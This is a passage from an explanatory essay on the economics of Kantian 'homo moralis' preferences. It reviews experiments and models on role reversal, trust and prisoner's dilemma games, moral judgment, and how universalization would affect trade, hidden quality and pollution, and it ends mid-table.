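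Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe try to separate β from κ using the unreminded choices. They assume that an unreminded seller never thinks of being the buyer, so only β can make her hold back. Under this assumption, her cutoff in the neutral wording is β/(1 − β), or about 0.25, and κ accounts for the rise to 0.53.

If sellers think of the other role even without a reminder, κ already affects their choices, though less than when they know the chances are equal. The table shows other values of κ and β that would produce the same two cutoffs.

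| What unreminded sellers have in mind | κ | β |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of being the buyer | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| A 25% chance of being the buyer | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| A 32% chance of being the buyer | 0.53 | 0 |
| Anything, if nobody universalizes and the reminder raises β | 0 | 0.20 before, 0.35 after |

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe call their assumption extreme but defend it as conservative, because it makes the estimate of κ too low if people already had the other role in mind. The second and third rows support this. But the last row shows that the estimate can also be too high, because being told about the buyer's role might make a seller care more about the buyer. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe assume in their defense that the reminder affects choices only through κ.

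The researchers considered asking participants how likely they thought they were to be the buyer, but decided against it because asking before the choices would itself have been a reminder, and asking afterward would have been too late. They also point out that people may think less about role reversal in the market wording than in the neutral one. If so, the difference in β might partly reflect whether role reversal came to mind.

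They also sort participants into two types. Both types have a positive κ in both wordings, and the type that more strongly dislikes being ahead has the lower κ. But in the market wording, that type has the higher κ when they include the people who never switched, so the pattern is weak evidence that the two motives replace each other.

### The order of the rounds

The round without the reminder always came first, because people can't be made to forget a reminder. The fall in selling among the same people could therefore partly come from making the same twenty choices again. They might have been tired, or wanted to make up for selling so often in the first round.

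In the neutral wording, people who had already done a round without the reminder sold 29% of the time when reminded, while people who started with the reminder sold 37% of the time. About half the 15-point fall could have come from the order of the rounds, although the two groups might also have differed by chance. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe suggest that differences between people explain the gap. In the market wording, both groups sold about 40% of the time, so that result is more secure. A wish to seem consistent would have reduced the effect by making people repeat their earlier choices.

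Even when the comparison is between different people, the reminded and unreminded rounds also differ in how the instructions are worded. The unreminded market instructions describe what "you" get from selling, while the reminded ones describe what "the Seller" gets. Someone deciding for "the Seller" may feel less attached to the extra points, whether or not she imagines being the buyer.

### Other reasons to keep the good

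One alternative explanation is that reminded participants care about having fair chances rather than about how many points each person ends up with. Suppose a participant expects her partner to sell in the version where the seller gains 10 and the buyer loses 90. If she sells too, they both have an expected payoff of 155. If she keeps the good, hers is 150 and his is 200, so a concern for fair chances gives her a reason to sell. If she expects him to keep the good, selling would give her a higher expected payoff than his, but anyone who dislikes being ahead enough to refuse for this reason would also refuse without the reminder. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe show that a concern for fair chances would make someone switch in the predicted direction only if she liked being behind, which other experiments have rarely found.

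Another possibility is that participants are more generous when they doubt that their choice will count. A choice made with the reminder counted only half the time. This makes no difference to someone who cares only about the results, but it can matter to someone who takes satisfaction in choosing decently even if nothing comes of it. If the seller would gain 10 points by selling, she gives up 10 points by refusing when her choice is certain to count, but only 5 on average when a coin decides whether it counts. In an experiment by Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger, people gave more when the experimenters were more likely to shred their decision instead of carrying it out.

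Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe reply that their reminder was about roles, not about whether a choice would count, and that their estimates of κ are significantly above zero. But anything that made reminded people sell less would also have produced a positive κ. A more informative test is whether the reminder has a larger effect when the buyer has more to lose, since the formula multiplies κ by the buyer's loss. The table shows average falls in the share of people who sold, calculated from the figures Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe publish for each set of payoffs.

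| Comparison | Buyer loses 10 to 30 | Buyer loses 90 to 215 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, same people | 12 points | 16 points |
| Neutral wording, different people | 9 points | 7 points |
| Market wording, same people | 3 points | 23 points |
| Market wording, different people | 17 points | 19 points |

The formula, using the estimates for everyone, predicts an average fall of only two or three percentage points in the middle column. The row for the same people in the market wording fits this well, but the other three rows don't. In one neutral version, the seller gains 10 points and the buyer loses 10, so a full role-reverser with no dislike of being ahead would be indifferent. Yet the share who sold fell from 69% to 42% among the same people. The middle column's averages are rough because it covers only four of the twenty sets of payoffs, but they suggest that the reminder did more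 than lead sellers to count κ times the buyer's loss.

An experiment in Cologne tested separately how people give when they are unsure whether their choice will count and when they are unsure of their role. Walkowitz (2017), in *On the Validity of Cost-Saving Methods in Dictator-Game Experiments*, used several versions of the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. In each version, 32 people decided how much of 10 euros to give away. People who knew their role and knew their choice would count gave 1.69 euros on average. When only half the pairs received any money from the game, people gave 1.47. When they made two choices and only one counted, they gave 1.63 and 1.81. When they chose before learning their roles, they gave 2.81.

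In every version except the standard one, a choice had a 50% chance of counting, yet only uncertainty about roles clearly raised giving. This is evidence against the explanation based on doubt, but the groups were small. The difference between 1.69 and 2.81 is barely significant at the 5% level, and a test comparing the full spread of gifts found no significant difference.

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe concede that their experiment can't rule out magical thinking. A participant who gets the reminder knows that her partner faces the same decision at the same time, and she may feel that if she keeps the good, he will too. They cite an experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Alger that measured people's beliefs and still found evidence of a Kantian motive.

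### Uncertain roles in other experiments

Economists often let everyone in a dictator game choose before assigning the roles, because this doubles the number of choices they can study. Some have therefore treated the effect of uncertain roles as a flaw in the method. In *The role of role uncertainty in modified dictator games* (a 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2011), Iriberri and Rey-Biel let people take the most money for themselves, give up some so that the other person gained more than the chooser lost, or give up some to make the other person lose money.

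When people didn't know their role, 64% of choices were generous and 1% were spiteful, but when they knew it, 69% were selfish and 11% were spiteful. When roles were uncertain, 74% of people were classified as wanting the largest total payoff, compared with only 21% when roles were known. Confusion doesn't seem to explain the result, since 93% of the people who took a test of the payment rules passed it, and generous choices were still the most common.

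Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that experimenters who want to measure people's concern for others should avoid uncertain roles. Walkowitz agrees, partly because what people gave when roles were uncertain was less closely related to other measures of their generosity. For one measure, the correlation fell from 0.67 in the standard game to 0.27. The drop could mean that uncertain roles bring in another motive, as Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe think, or just that they make choices more erratic. Researchers still have to decide which choices show what people really care about, and they can't decide that from the size of the effect.

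In *Standard vs random dictator games* (Mesa-Vázquez, Rodriguez-Lara and Urbano, 2021), 88 students in Seville decided how much of 10 euros they would give away if chosen to divide the money. They made this decision for each of eleven probabilities of being the divider rather than the recipient, from 100% to zero. They gave more when their own choice was less likely to count. Role-reversal reasoning predicts this, because someone who is more likely to be the recipient gives that role more weight. But the same pattern would appear if people are generous when it costs them little, so the result doesn't favor either explanation.

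In the Seville experiment, half the students saw the probability that they would divide the money, and they gave 3.69 euros on average. The other half saw the probability that they would receive it, and they gave 4.89. Both groups faced the same probabilities, so the difference came from which role the instructions emphasized. Mesa-Vázquez and colleagues think people felt less ownership of the money when they read about being the recipient. The result also fits the idea that people give the other role more weight when reminded of it.

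Some experiments find no effect. Walkowitz cites one by Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel whose results suggest that role uncertainty doesn't matter, and Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe mention surveys of the research that include several mixed or null results. They also note that when role uncertainty does have an effect, it tends to make people kinder.

### Playing both roles

Even if imagining the other role makes people kinder, Burks, Carpenter and Verhoogen (2003), in *Playing both roles in the trust game*, found that actually playing it made them less kind. In a trust game, a sender has 10 dollars and can pass any part of it to a partner. The experimenters triple what she passes, and the partner decides how much to send back. The researchers had 130 students at Middlebury College play the game in one of three ways.

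Students who played only one role passed 6.50 dollars on average, and their partners returned 40% of what they received. A second group played both roles, with a different partner in each, but learned about the second role only after they had passed their money. They passed 6.52 dollars and returned 25%. A third group, who knew from the start that they would play both roles, passed 4.73 dollars and returned 14%.

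Burks and colleagues had expected the students to follow the Golden Rule and be more generous. They suggest that playing both roles instead makes people feel less responsible for each other, since a partner who does badly in one role has another chance to earn money in the other. Several students said something similar when asked afterward. But the researchers didn't test this against other explanations, such as that playing both roles made the task seem more like a competition.

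The low returns are consistent with the homo moralis formula. If everyone sent back a dollar more, each player would lose a dollar in one role and gain it in the other, so universalizing gives her no reason to return anything. But it gives her a reason to pass money, because each dollar passed becomes three. If everyone passed a dollar more and returned nothing, each player would be two dollars better off. A player with a κ above 1/3 would pass all her money even if she expected nothing back.

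The students who knew about both roles nonetheless passed less. They may have correctly expected to get little back. Each dollar they passed returned only 51 cents, compared with $1.31 when people played a single role. An expected return that low could stop a player with a κ of about 0.2 from passing money. If that is why they passed less, the prospect of playing both roles had a stronger effect on people's trust in each other than on how much they universalized.

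Playing both roles has had mixed results in other games. Burks and colleagues describe one experiment in which people who played both roles trusted each other more. They also cite studies of ultimatum bargaining with conflicting results on whether people who play both roles demand more or less for themselves.

### One choice for every position

Mesa-Vázquez and colleagues distinguish uncertain roles from a true veil of ignorance. Behind the veil, a person's choice takes effect whichever position she gets, so she can have a selfish reason to consider everyone.

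Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, used this kind of veil in seven experiments with 6,261 people. They first asked participants what they would want to happen in a dilemma if they could turn out to be any of the people affected. Suppose a doctor can save either one patient or five others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six survives with probability 5/6 if the doctor saves the five, and 1/6 otherwise. She would prefer saving the five even if she cared only about herself, whatever her κ.

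The participants then considered the same dilemma without the veil. Those who had done the exercise more often favored the greater good in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical one and a policy question about self-driving cars. They also more often chose the more effective of two charities for a real donation. Huang and colleagues found that practice with probabilities, or with taking another person's perspective in general, didn't explain the change.

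The second answers are more relevant to role reversal than the first, because the veil no longer gave people a selfish reason for their choice. But they were deciding which patients a doctor should save or which charity should get a donation, so they weren't being asked to give up an advantage of their own, as the sellers in Toulouse were. Even after the reminder, those sellers lost points if they kept the good.

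## Can the motive be told apart from fairness and reciprocity?

A seller who keeps the defective good may be universalizing, caring about the buyer, or trying not to get too far ahead of him. We can't tell which from her choice alone. Economists look for games in which these motives lead to different choices. They write a utility function that gives each motive its own weight, and have people play many such games. They also ask each person what she expects the others to do, since she may cooperate only because she expects cooperation in return. They then find the weights that best fit the choices, allowing for some mistakes, as in the Toulouse experiment.

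### A payoff she doesn't expect to get

*Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024) includes two trust games that show how this can work. The sender can leave both players with 30 points each or trust the responder to decide. The responder can then share equally, which gives each player 50 points in one game and 70 in the other, or keep 90 and leave the sender with 10 in either game.

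A sender who is sure that no responder would share faces the same choice in both games: 30 points each, or 10 for her and 90 for the responder. If she is an altruist, she trusts him in both games when α is at least 1/3 and in neither when it is lower. A dislike of inequality counts equally against trusting him in both games. Reciprocity, the wish to repay kind or unkind treatment, doesn't affect her because she moves first. None of these motives could make her trust him in only one of the games.

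Universalization could, because she also imagines meeting a responder who follows her own plan. The table shows her utility from each plan if κ is 0.3 and she expects half of senders to trust her when she is the responder.

| Her plan | Sharing gives 50 each | Sharing gives 70 each |
|---|---|---|
| Don't trust, keep | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Trust, keep | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Don't trust, share | 33.5 | 37 |
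| Trust, share | 32.5 | 42 |

She neither trusts nor shares in the first game but does both in the second, although she is as sure as before that her partner will keep the points. Laslier's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers players who follow the same plan and expect each other to, whereas she would share but doesn't expect her partner to.

In the experiment, 18% of people trusted the responder in the first game and 46% in the second. The increase alone doesn't show that they universalized, because people also expected more responders to share in the second game (31% on average, compared with 19% in the first). Even a selfish sender should trust the responder in the second game if she thinks at least a third would share. To distinguish universalization from self-interest, the researchers need each person's own expectations.

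### Eighteen games in Tilburg

Van Leeuwen and Alger had 136 people at Tilburg University play six trust games, six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first, and six ultimatum games. In each ultimatum game, the proposer could make only an even offer or one particular uneven offer. Everyone chose for both roles, knowing that each was equally likely, and then estimated how often other people would take each action. They earned money for their choices in one randomly drawn game and for the accuracy of their estimates in another, so they couldn't use their estimates to hedge their choices.

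The main formula takes the utility of homo moralis and subtracts one penalty for each point by which the player falls behind her partner and another for each point by which she gets ahead. For 24 people, at least one of the fitted weights was implausibly large, so the main analysis covers the other 112. Van Leeuwen and Alger first fit a single set of weights to all 112, then treat them as a mixture of two or three types and estimate each type's weights and share of the population together.

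| Type | Share of people | κ | Dislike of being behind | Dislike of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as one person | 100% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Two types: first | 62% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Two types: second | 38% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Three types: first | 48% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Three types: second | 17% | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Three types: third | 36% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

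Every type has a positive κ, so none is purely selfish. But a κ of 0.10 is too small on its own to stop a seller from taking 90 points from a buyer to gain 10 for herself. Stopping her would require a κ above 1/9.

The ultimatum games may help explain why the type with 38% of the people has any κ, even though these people defected in every position in 84% of the prisoner's dilemmas and neither trusted nor shared in 83% of the trust games. In one ultimatum game, the uneven offer gives the responder 15 points and the proposer 85, and both get 10 if the responder refuses. By accepting, a responder with this type's weights gains 5 points but falls 70 behind, which she counts as a loss of 12.6, so her dislike of being behind would make her refuse.

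Now suppose she would make the same offer herself. If both players made and accepted this offer, they would average 50 points over the two roles, compared with 10 if both made it and refused it. Even at κ = 0.10, this difference is enough to make her accept if she expects about half of proposers to make the offer. People of this type did accept nearly all uneven offers.

However, the responder could accept either because moral concern offsets a strong dislike of being behind, or because her dislike is weak and she has no moral concern. When van Leeuwen and Alger leave universalization out of the formula, their estimate of this type's dislike of being behind falls from 0.18 to 0.06. The responder then counts being 70 points behind as a loss of only 4.2, so she accepts without any moral concern. Similarly, in the individual estimates, people with a higher κ also tend to have a stronger dislike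 of being behind.

### How much universalization adds

Researchers can choose between such descriptions by comparing how well they fit all the choices. Van Leeuwen and Alger use a score that improves when a formula makes the observed choices more likely, but worsens with each added weight and with any doubt about who belongs to which type. They also estimate the weights from 17 games and use them to predict choices in the eighteenth. Guessing at random would predict about 21% of choices correctly.

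| Motives besides self-interest | Fit with three types (lower is better) | Correct predictions, three types | Correct predictions, separate weights for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Dislike of being behind or ahead | 4,606 | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| The same, with universalization | 4,532 | 55.8% | 55.5% |
| The same, with reciprocity | 4,499 | 55.3% | 59.1% |
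| The same, with both | 4,442 | 55.2% | 58.8% |

Universalization and reciprocity each improve the fit, and including both improves it further, so they don't capture exactly the same pattern. But universalization adds little predictive accuracy. It raises accuracy by 1.6 points with three types and by 0.3 points with separate weights, and slightly lowers it when the formula already includes reciprocity.

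The reciprocity estimates are also hard to interpret. Some people seem to mind being behind less when their partner has treated them badly, and to mind being ahead less when their partner has been kind. Van Leeuwen and Alger call these results counterintuitive. They find fewer such results when they assume each extra point matters less to someone who already has more.

That assumption also raises κ from 0.10 to 0.20 when a single set of preferences is estimated for everyone. Including universalization then improves predictive accuracy by more than four percentage points in models with one or two types of people, but not in models with three. About 41% of people appear to enjoy being ahead. These models fit the choices better than those in which every point has the same value, so the evidence for universalization is stronger than the table suggests. However, its estimated weight depends on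 how people value money.

Van Leeuwen and Alger also look for the formula that best balances fit and simplicity for each person. That formula includes universalization for only 21 of the 112 people, compared with 77 for a dislike of being ahead. Another 21 people are best described as purely selfish. But with 18 games per person, a weak motive is easy to miss. A type can have a positive κ even if most of its members' choices are too few or too erratic to reveal it individually.

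### Six motives in one dilemma

Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) compared motives separately in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*. In their experiment, 96 students in Zurich played one prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Two cooperators got 30 points each, two defectors got 10 each, and a lone defector got 50 while the cooperator got 5. Each student chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move, then estimated how often others would cooperate in reply.

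Miettinen and colleagues tested six utility functions: self-interest, altruism, inequality aversion, universalization, a concern for the other player that can be stronger when one is ahead, and a version of that concern that also weakens if the other player has defected. They divided the students into eight groups by their choices, found the best weights for each group, and counted the students whose choices fit.

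This count favors formulas that allow almost anything, so in a second comparison Miettinen and colleagues subtracted a measure of how many combinations of expectations and choices each formula would allow. They used four groups this time, based only on the students' replies. For the same groups, they also calculated a standard statistical score that penalizes extra weights.

| Motive | Students whose choices fit | Fit minus permissiveness (higher is better) | Statistical score (lower is better) |
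|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Altruism | 44% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Inequality aversion | 60% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Concern that depends on who is ahead | 82% | 0.26 | 208 |
| The same, with reciprocity | 83% | 0.26 | 218 |
| Universalization | 83% | 0.33 | 289 |

Universalization ties for first in the raw count, ranks first when formulas are penalized for permissiveness, and ranks fourth on the statistical score. When all 96 students must have the same weights, the best estimate of κ is zero, and universalization does no better than self-interest. The ranking therefore depends on the scoring rule and on how much the weights may vary between students. None of these comparisons tests the formulas on choices that weren't used to estimate the weights.

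Much of universalization's success comes from 33 students who cooperated as first movers and planned to cooperate in reply only if the other player had cooperated. Universalization can explain all 33, but only if their κ is at least 0.8. A player who returns cooperation gives up 20 points and raises the two players' total by only 5, so she must give the universalized payoff a great deal of weight. A player with such a high κ who plans to reply this way would also cooperate first, whatever she expected others to do, so the students' expectations couldn't count against this explanation.

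A κ of 0.8 is far above the 0.10 in Tilburg, partly because Miettinen and colleagues try to explain the choices with one motive at a time. The 17% type from Tilburg would also return cooperation in the Zurich game, despite a κ of only 0.15, mainly because they would dislike being 45 points ahead. A formula with several motives can therefore explain the same choice with a much smaller κ.

The Zurich students also tended to expect others to act as they did. Those who returned cooperation but not defection thought 67% of others would return cooperation, while those who always defected as second movers thought 35% would. The true figure was 47%. Ignoring these differences in expectations can make people look more moral than they are. When van Leeuwen and Alger assume that everyone correctly predicts how others behave, their estimate of a single κ for the whole group rises from 0.10 to 0.27, although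 the formula then fits the choices less well.

Measured expectations could also hide some moral motivation, because participants in both experiments reported them after choosing. Someone who had cooperated on principle might then have convinced herself that others would cooperate too, making her choice look like self-interest.

### Judging what other people do

Psychologists have also looked for universalization in people's judgments of whether someone else's action is wrong. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, describe cases in which an action is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In one case, twenty vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three use it, but if more than seven do, the fish are sure to die out by the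 end of the summer. One vacationer, John, wants to use it.

Levine and colleagues think people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to use the hook, not what would happen if everyone used it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone already feels free to become one and few people want to. In their model, a person compares *U*(0), the total well-being if nobody uses the hook, with *U*(*n*), the total if all *n* people who want to use it do so. The larger *U*(0) − *U*(*n*) is, the less likely she is to judge John's action acceptable.

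A person who universalizes will therefore object to John using the hook whenever the number of people who *want* to use it is above the threshold, even if the rest have decided not to. If ten people want the hook but only John will use it, a person who considers only the actual result has no objection, because one hook does no harm. Someone who fears that the others will use it too should object mostly when their number is near the threshold, because one more user makes little difference when there are fewer, and the fish are lost anyway when there are more. Levine and colleagues report that people's judgments ruled out the alternative models, including one in which people simply follow what others think is wrong.

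Levine and colleagues also asked people which explanations they found convincing. For threshold cases, participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses, compared with 20% for harm to someone and 32% for unfairness. But they also accepted it in 52% of responses about cases such as hitting a person, where the harm alone explains what is wrong. Accepting a reason when someone offers it is weaker evidence of using that reason than judging cases in line with it. The researchers also studied children aged 4 to 11, and MIT News reports that even the four-year-olds could reason by universalizing.

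In the fishing case, people read exactly how many hooks would be too many. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, instead had participants work out the consequences themselves. Participants watched short animations in which one of eight characters waiting in line for water left the line and went straight to the water. On some of the 39 maps, all eight could have done the same without trouble, but on others they would have blocked each other's way. One group of 49 people judged whether leaving the line was acceptable, without being prompted to think about what would happen if everyone did it.

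The researchers simulated that case on a computer. People judged leaving the line more acceptable on maps where everyone could have done it, even after the researchers accounted for how much the one person's action helped or harmed the others. Predictions based on all these measures had a correlation of 0.89 with people's actual average judgments, compared with 0.84 without the simulated case. The simulated case was a significant predictor for 64% of individuals. Kwon and colleagues describe those who universalized in the earlier research by Levine and colleagues as a "substantial minority".

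Another 50 people estimated how well things would go if everyone felt free to leave the line. Their estimates mostly agreed with the simulation, but they also varied with how the one person who left had fared, even on the same map. People may therefore find it hard to separate the imagined case from what they have just seen.

These studies test universalization across many people, which can give a different answer from role reversal between two. If John imagines being another vacationer while that person uses the hook, he finds no objection, because one hook doesn't affect anyone else's catch. He finds a problem only when he imagines many people using it. In the line, imagining oneself as the person being overtaken would draw attention to the harm to that person, which Kwon and colleagues measured separately from what would happen if everyone left. The judges also had nothing to lose, and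 someone who thinks John shouldn't use the hook might still use it herself.

### Are some people simply Kantian?

Van Leeuwen and Alger assume that a person has the same κ in all 18 games. If κ were a general trait, we might expect people who put principle before results in one setting to do so in others. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, tested whether they do. Their six main tasks included a rule-following task and a version of the trolley dilemma with real stakes, in which a person can save several others by sacrificing one. Participants also made six standard choices between their own interests and someone else's.

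Depending on the task, between 20% and 44% of choices put means before ends. But individuals did not do so consistently, and choices in the trolley dilemma predicted none of the other choices between ends and means. People's generosity was fairly consistent but unrelated to how they chose between ends and means.

This counts against the idea that some people are Kantian in everything they do, but is only indirect evidence about κ. A player who fully reverses the roles in the trolley dilemma would sacrifice one person to save five, just as she would want a doctor to save five patients instead of one. Bénabou and colleagues would class her as someone who cares about results, because she judges the imagined case by its consequences. Their findings are better evidence about Kant's own kind of principle than about the economists' version.

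The Tilburg predictions suggest that people are at least partly consistent across similar games. Weights from 17 games predicted more choices in the eighteenth than self-interest did. But anonymous pairs played all the games for points in one laboratory session, and most of the improvement came from motives other than universalization. A person's κ could still differ between family and strangers, as the evolutionary model predicts.

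### From weights to reasons

A positive κ means that a person's choices vary with the payoffs roughly as they would if she universalized, whether or not she actually does. A sender who trusts a responder when sharing gives 70 points each may have asked what would happen if both players followed her plan, or she may have found the large payoff tempting. Miettinen and colleagues find that people tend to overestimate the chance of a favorable outcome, especially when a lot depends on it. If her stated expectation doesn't fully reflect that optimism, her estimated κ will partly measure optimism rather than morality.

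Stated expectations can help separate κ from magical thinking, but only if people report what they feel. Someone might feel that sharing makes her partner more likely to share, yet still give a realistic estimate when the experimenter asks. Van Leeuwen and Alger also note that motives outside their formula, such as guilt or concern for one's image, could explain some of the choices.

An experimenter could test for the reasoning more directly by hiding the payoffs and recording which ones each player looks up before choosing. A sender who is certain that her partner will keep the points doesn't need to know what they would each get if he shared, unless she is thinking about what would happen if he followed her plan. If she never looks up those payoffs, she can't be universalizing, even if a κ of 0.3 fits her choices well.

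## What would change in markets if buyers and sellers reasoned this way?

If buyers and sellers gave some weight to universalization, they might miss fewer good trades, pass on fewer defective goods and pollute less. Economists have worked out when this would happen by assuming that people are homo moralis and deriving the equilibria. Their theorems describe imaginary people with exactly those preferences. There is far less empirical evidence, and most of it concerns small parts of the argument.

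### One price for both roles

The earlier object, worth 20 to its owner and 50 to the buyer, could be traded in Rivero-Wildemauwe's trading game. Each player picks an asking price and a buying limit before a coin flip decides who sells. They trade at the seller's price if the buyer's limit is at least that high. Otherwise they don't trade, and they can't haggle.

Two players with κ = 0 can settle on any price from 20 to 50, but they can also fail to trade. If each plans to ask for 60 and pay at most 10, neither gains by changing plans alone, because the other offers too little as a buyer and asks too much as a seller. They might also trade only when one particular player is the seller, or trade at 25 when one player sells and at 45 when the other does.

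Even a κ of 0.01 rules out all of these outcomes. A player who plans to ask for 60 and pay at most 10 has a universalized payoff of zero. If she switches to asking for 35 and paying up to 35, she still won't trade with her partner, so the switch doesn't change her actual payoff, but her universalized payoff rises to 15. Her partner then has a reason to trade with her. Rivero-Wildemauwe proves that for any κ strictly between 0 and 1, the players always trade, and at the same price whoever sells. The proof covers pure strategies, as do the other theorems about this model. The players always trade even if only one of them is moral.

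The theorem assumes that the players have reached an equilibrium, so each is responding to the other's plan. Two strangers who haven't settled on a price may still fail to trade.

Players with κ = 1 can fail to trade even in equilibrium. Suppose one asks for 45 and pays up to 48, while the other asks for 22 and pays up to 25. Each player cares only whether their own plan would lead to trade if both players followed it, and both plans would. They trade at 22 when the second player is the seller, but they don't trade when the first is. Full morality can therefore prevent trades that a small degree of morality would have secured.

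Partial morality also helps when the seller doesn't know what the object is worth to the buyer. Suppose it is worth 20 to her and, with equal chances, either 50 or 90 to him, and only he knows which. A selfish seller might ask for 85, which earns her 32.5 on average, rather than 50, which earns her 30. Buyers who value the object at 50 then go without it, although they value it more than she does. Any κ strictly between 0 and 1 rules out this outcome too.

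### When the seller knows that the good is bad

Now suppose half of all items are good and half are bad, and only the seller knows which kind she has. A good item is worth 30 points to the seller and 60 to the buyer. A bad one is worth 20 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, so selling it wastes 10 points. A plan now consists of a price for a good item, a price for a bad item and a buying limit. I chose these numbers to illustrate Rivero-Wildemauwe's theorems.

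If an item could be worth either 60 or 10 to a selfish buyer who can't tell which, the buyer will pay up to the average, 35. Two selfish players can therefore trade both kinds of item at any price from 30 to 35, or not trade at all. They can't trade only good items, because if the buyer is willing to pay at least 30, the owner of a bad item can gain at least 10 by selling it.

A moral owner of a bad item weighs her gain against κ times the buyer's loss, as in the sale of the defective good. At a price of 30, she gains 10 and he loses 20, so she sells if κ is at most 1/2. A higher price makes selling more tempting. At 35, she gains 15 and he loses 25, so she sells if κ is at most 3/5.

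But she can also change her buying plan. Suppose both players trade both kinds of item at 34, and one of them lowers her buying limit and her price for good items to just under 34, while still asking 34 for bad ones. If both followed this new plan, they would trade only good items, and her universalized payoff would rise from 5 to 7.5. With her actual partner, she still sells both kinds and gives up only her own purchases, which were worth an average of one point each. With κ = 0.2, she would switch to this plan at any price above 33.75.

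This is an odd way to satisfy a moral concern, since she still sells bad items. But it means trade in both kinds can't last at high prices. As κ rises from 0 to 1/2, the range of possible prices narrows from 30–35 to exactly 30. Bad items keep selling until κ exceeds 1/2, then stop selling altogether. The average gain from a meeting, counting both players, rises from 10 points to 15.

The outcome also depends on the share of good items. If only 30% are good, an item of unknown quality is worth 25 to the buyer, less than the owner of a good one would accept. Selfish players then don't trade at all, while players with κ of at least 1/2 can trade good items. If 80% are good, buyers will pay more, and the higher price can keep bad items on sale until κ passes about 0.71.

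At κ = 1, bad items can return to the market. Suppose one player asks for 30 for a good item and 40 for a bad one, and pays up to 35. The other asks for 45 and 55, and pays up to 50. If both players followed the same plan, whichever it was, they would trade only good items. But because their plans differ, the first player sells her bad items to the second, since she asks for 40 and he pays up to 50. He never sells her anything, because he asks for at least 45 and she pays at most 35.

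In Rivero-Wildemauwe's summary, the slightest morality makes the market efficient when every trade is worthwhile, meaning that even a bad item is worth more to the buyer than to its owner. The theorem about hidden quality also requires buyers to value an item of unknown quality at least as much as the owner of a good item values that item. When they don't, selfish owners of good items leave the market, which economists call the lemons problem, after a 1970 article by George Akerlof. In that case, partly moral players have no equilibrium in pure strategies, so the theorem doesn't show that morality would bring the good items back.

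The estimates of κ from Toulouse and Tilburg are roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for the average person, well below the 1/2 needed in the example. If these estimates carry over to markets, bad items would stay on sale. The Toulouse results also suggest that people are more willing to sell a defective good in a market.

### Why kindness helps less

An altruist who owns a bad item faces the same temptation as a moral player who owns one, with α in place of κ. The table shows what each kind of player can trade in equilibrium when half the items are good.

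| Weight (κ or α) | Homo moralis | Altruists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both kinds, or nothing | Both kinds, or nothing |
| 0.1 | Both kinds | Both kinds, or nothing |
| 0.3 | Both kinds | Both kinds, only good items, or nothing |
| 0.6 | Only good items | Both kinds, or only good items |

Altruism makes the best outcome *possible* at a lower weight, starting at α = 0.2, because an altruistic owner will sell a good item for less than it is worth to her. But it doesn't rule out the worse outcomes. Two altruists can fail to trade when α is below 1/2, and they can trade bad items at any α below 1.

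This happens because altruistic buyers are too generous. With α = 0.6, a buyer will pay 40 for an item worth 35 to him on average, because he counts the seller's average gain of 15 as 9. At that price, the owner of a bad item gains 20 and counts the buyer's loss of 30 as only 18, so she sells it. A moral buyer has no such reason to overpay, because the price cancels out when he universalizes.

The theorem about altruists becomes less worrying as α increases. When α is above 0.8, bad items sell only if buyers pay more than 60, which is more than even a good item is worth to them. It is hard to imagine a market where buyers do this, although very kind people might well overpay each other.

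### Bargaining with and without roles

In Rivero-Wildemauwe's equilibria, both players expect the same payoff before the coin toss, but the price can still be so high that whoever becomes the seller gets nearly all the gain. Rivero-Wildemauwe contrasts the model with earlier work on players in identical positions, including *Moral preferences in bargaining* by Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu (2024), which applies homo moralis to a bargaining game that goes back to John Nash.

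A simple game of this type shows the effect of unequal roles. Two players each demand part of 100 points, and they get what they asked for only if the demands add up to 100 or less. Selfish players can settle on any division. If κ is 0.2 and the players have no roles, a player who could get 60 values it at only 48, because two players who both demanded 60 would get nothing. She would rather ask for 50. An even split is always an equilibrium, and once κ is above about 0.38, it is the only one.

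If a coin toss decides which player is the seller and which is the buyer, the plan "demand 70 as the seller and 30 as the buyer" works when both follow it, and each averages 50. This plan is an equilibrium for every κ, as is one that gives the seller 95. Universalization therefore favors equal shares between players in identical positions, but not once they have different roles.

### A consumer among many

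A buyer can also harm people who have no part in the trade. In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, each consumer decides whether to buy one unit of a polluting product, and everyone in the population shares the damage equally. If each unit does 10 euros' worth of damage in a population of *n* people, a buyer bears only 10/*n* euros of the damage from her own purchase.

A moral consumer chooses a rule, such as "buy if it is worth at least 5 euros more to me than the price", and imagines that each other person adopts the rule with probability κ. They would apply it to their own tastes, so she isn't asking what would happen if everyone bought the product. Each purchase by someone else would also cost her 10/*n* euros, and there are *n* − 1 other people. She therefore buys only if the product is worth more than its price by at least

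10 × [1/*n* + κ(*n* − 1)/*n*]

| People | Selfish (κ = 0) | κ = 0.2 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €5.00 | €6.00 | €10.00 |
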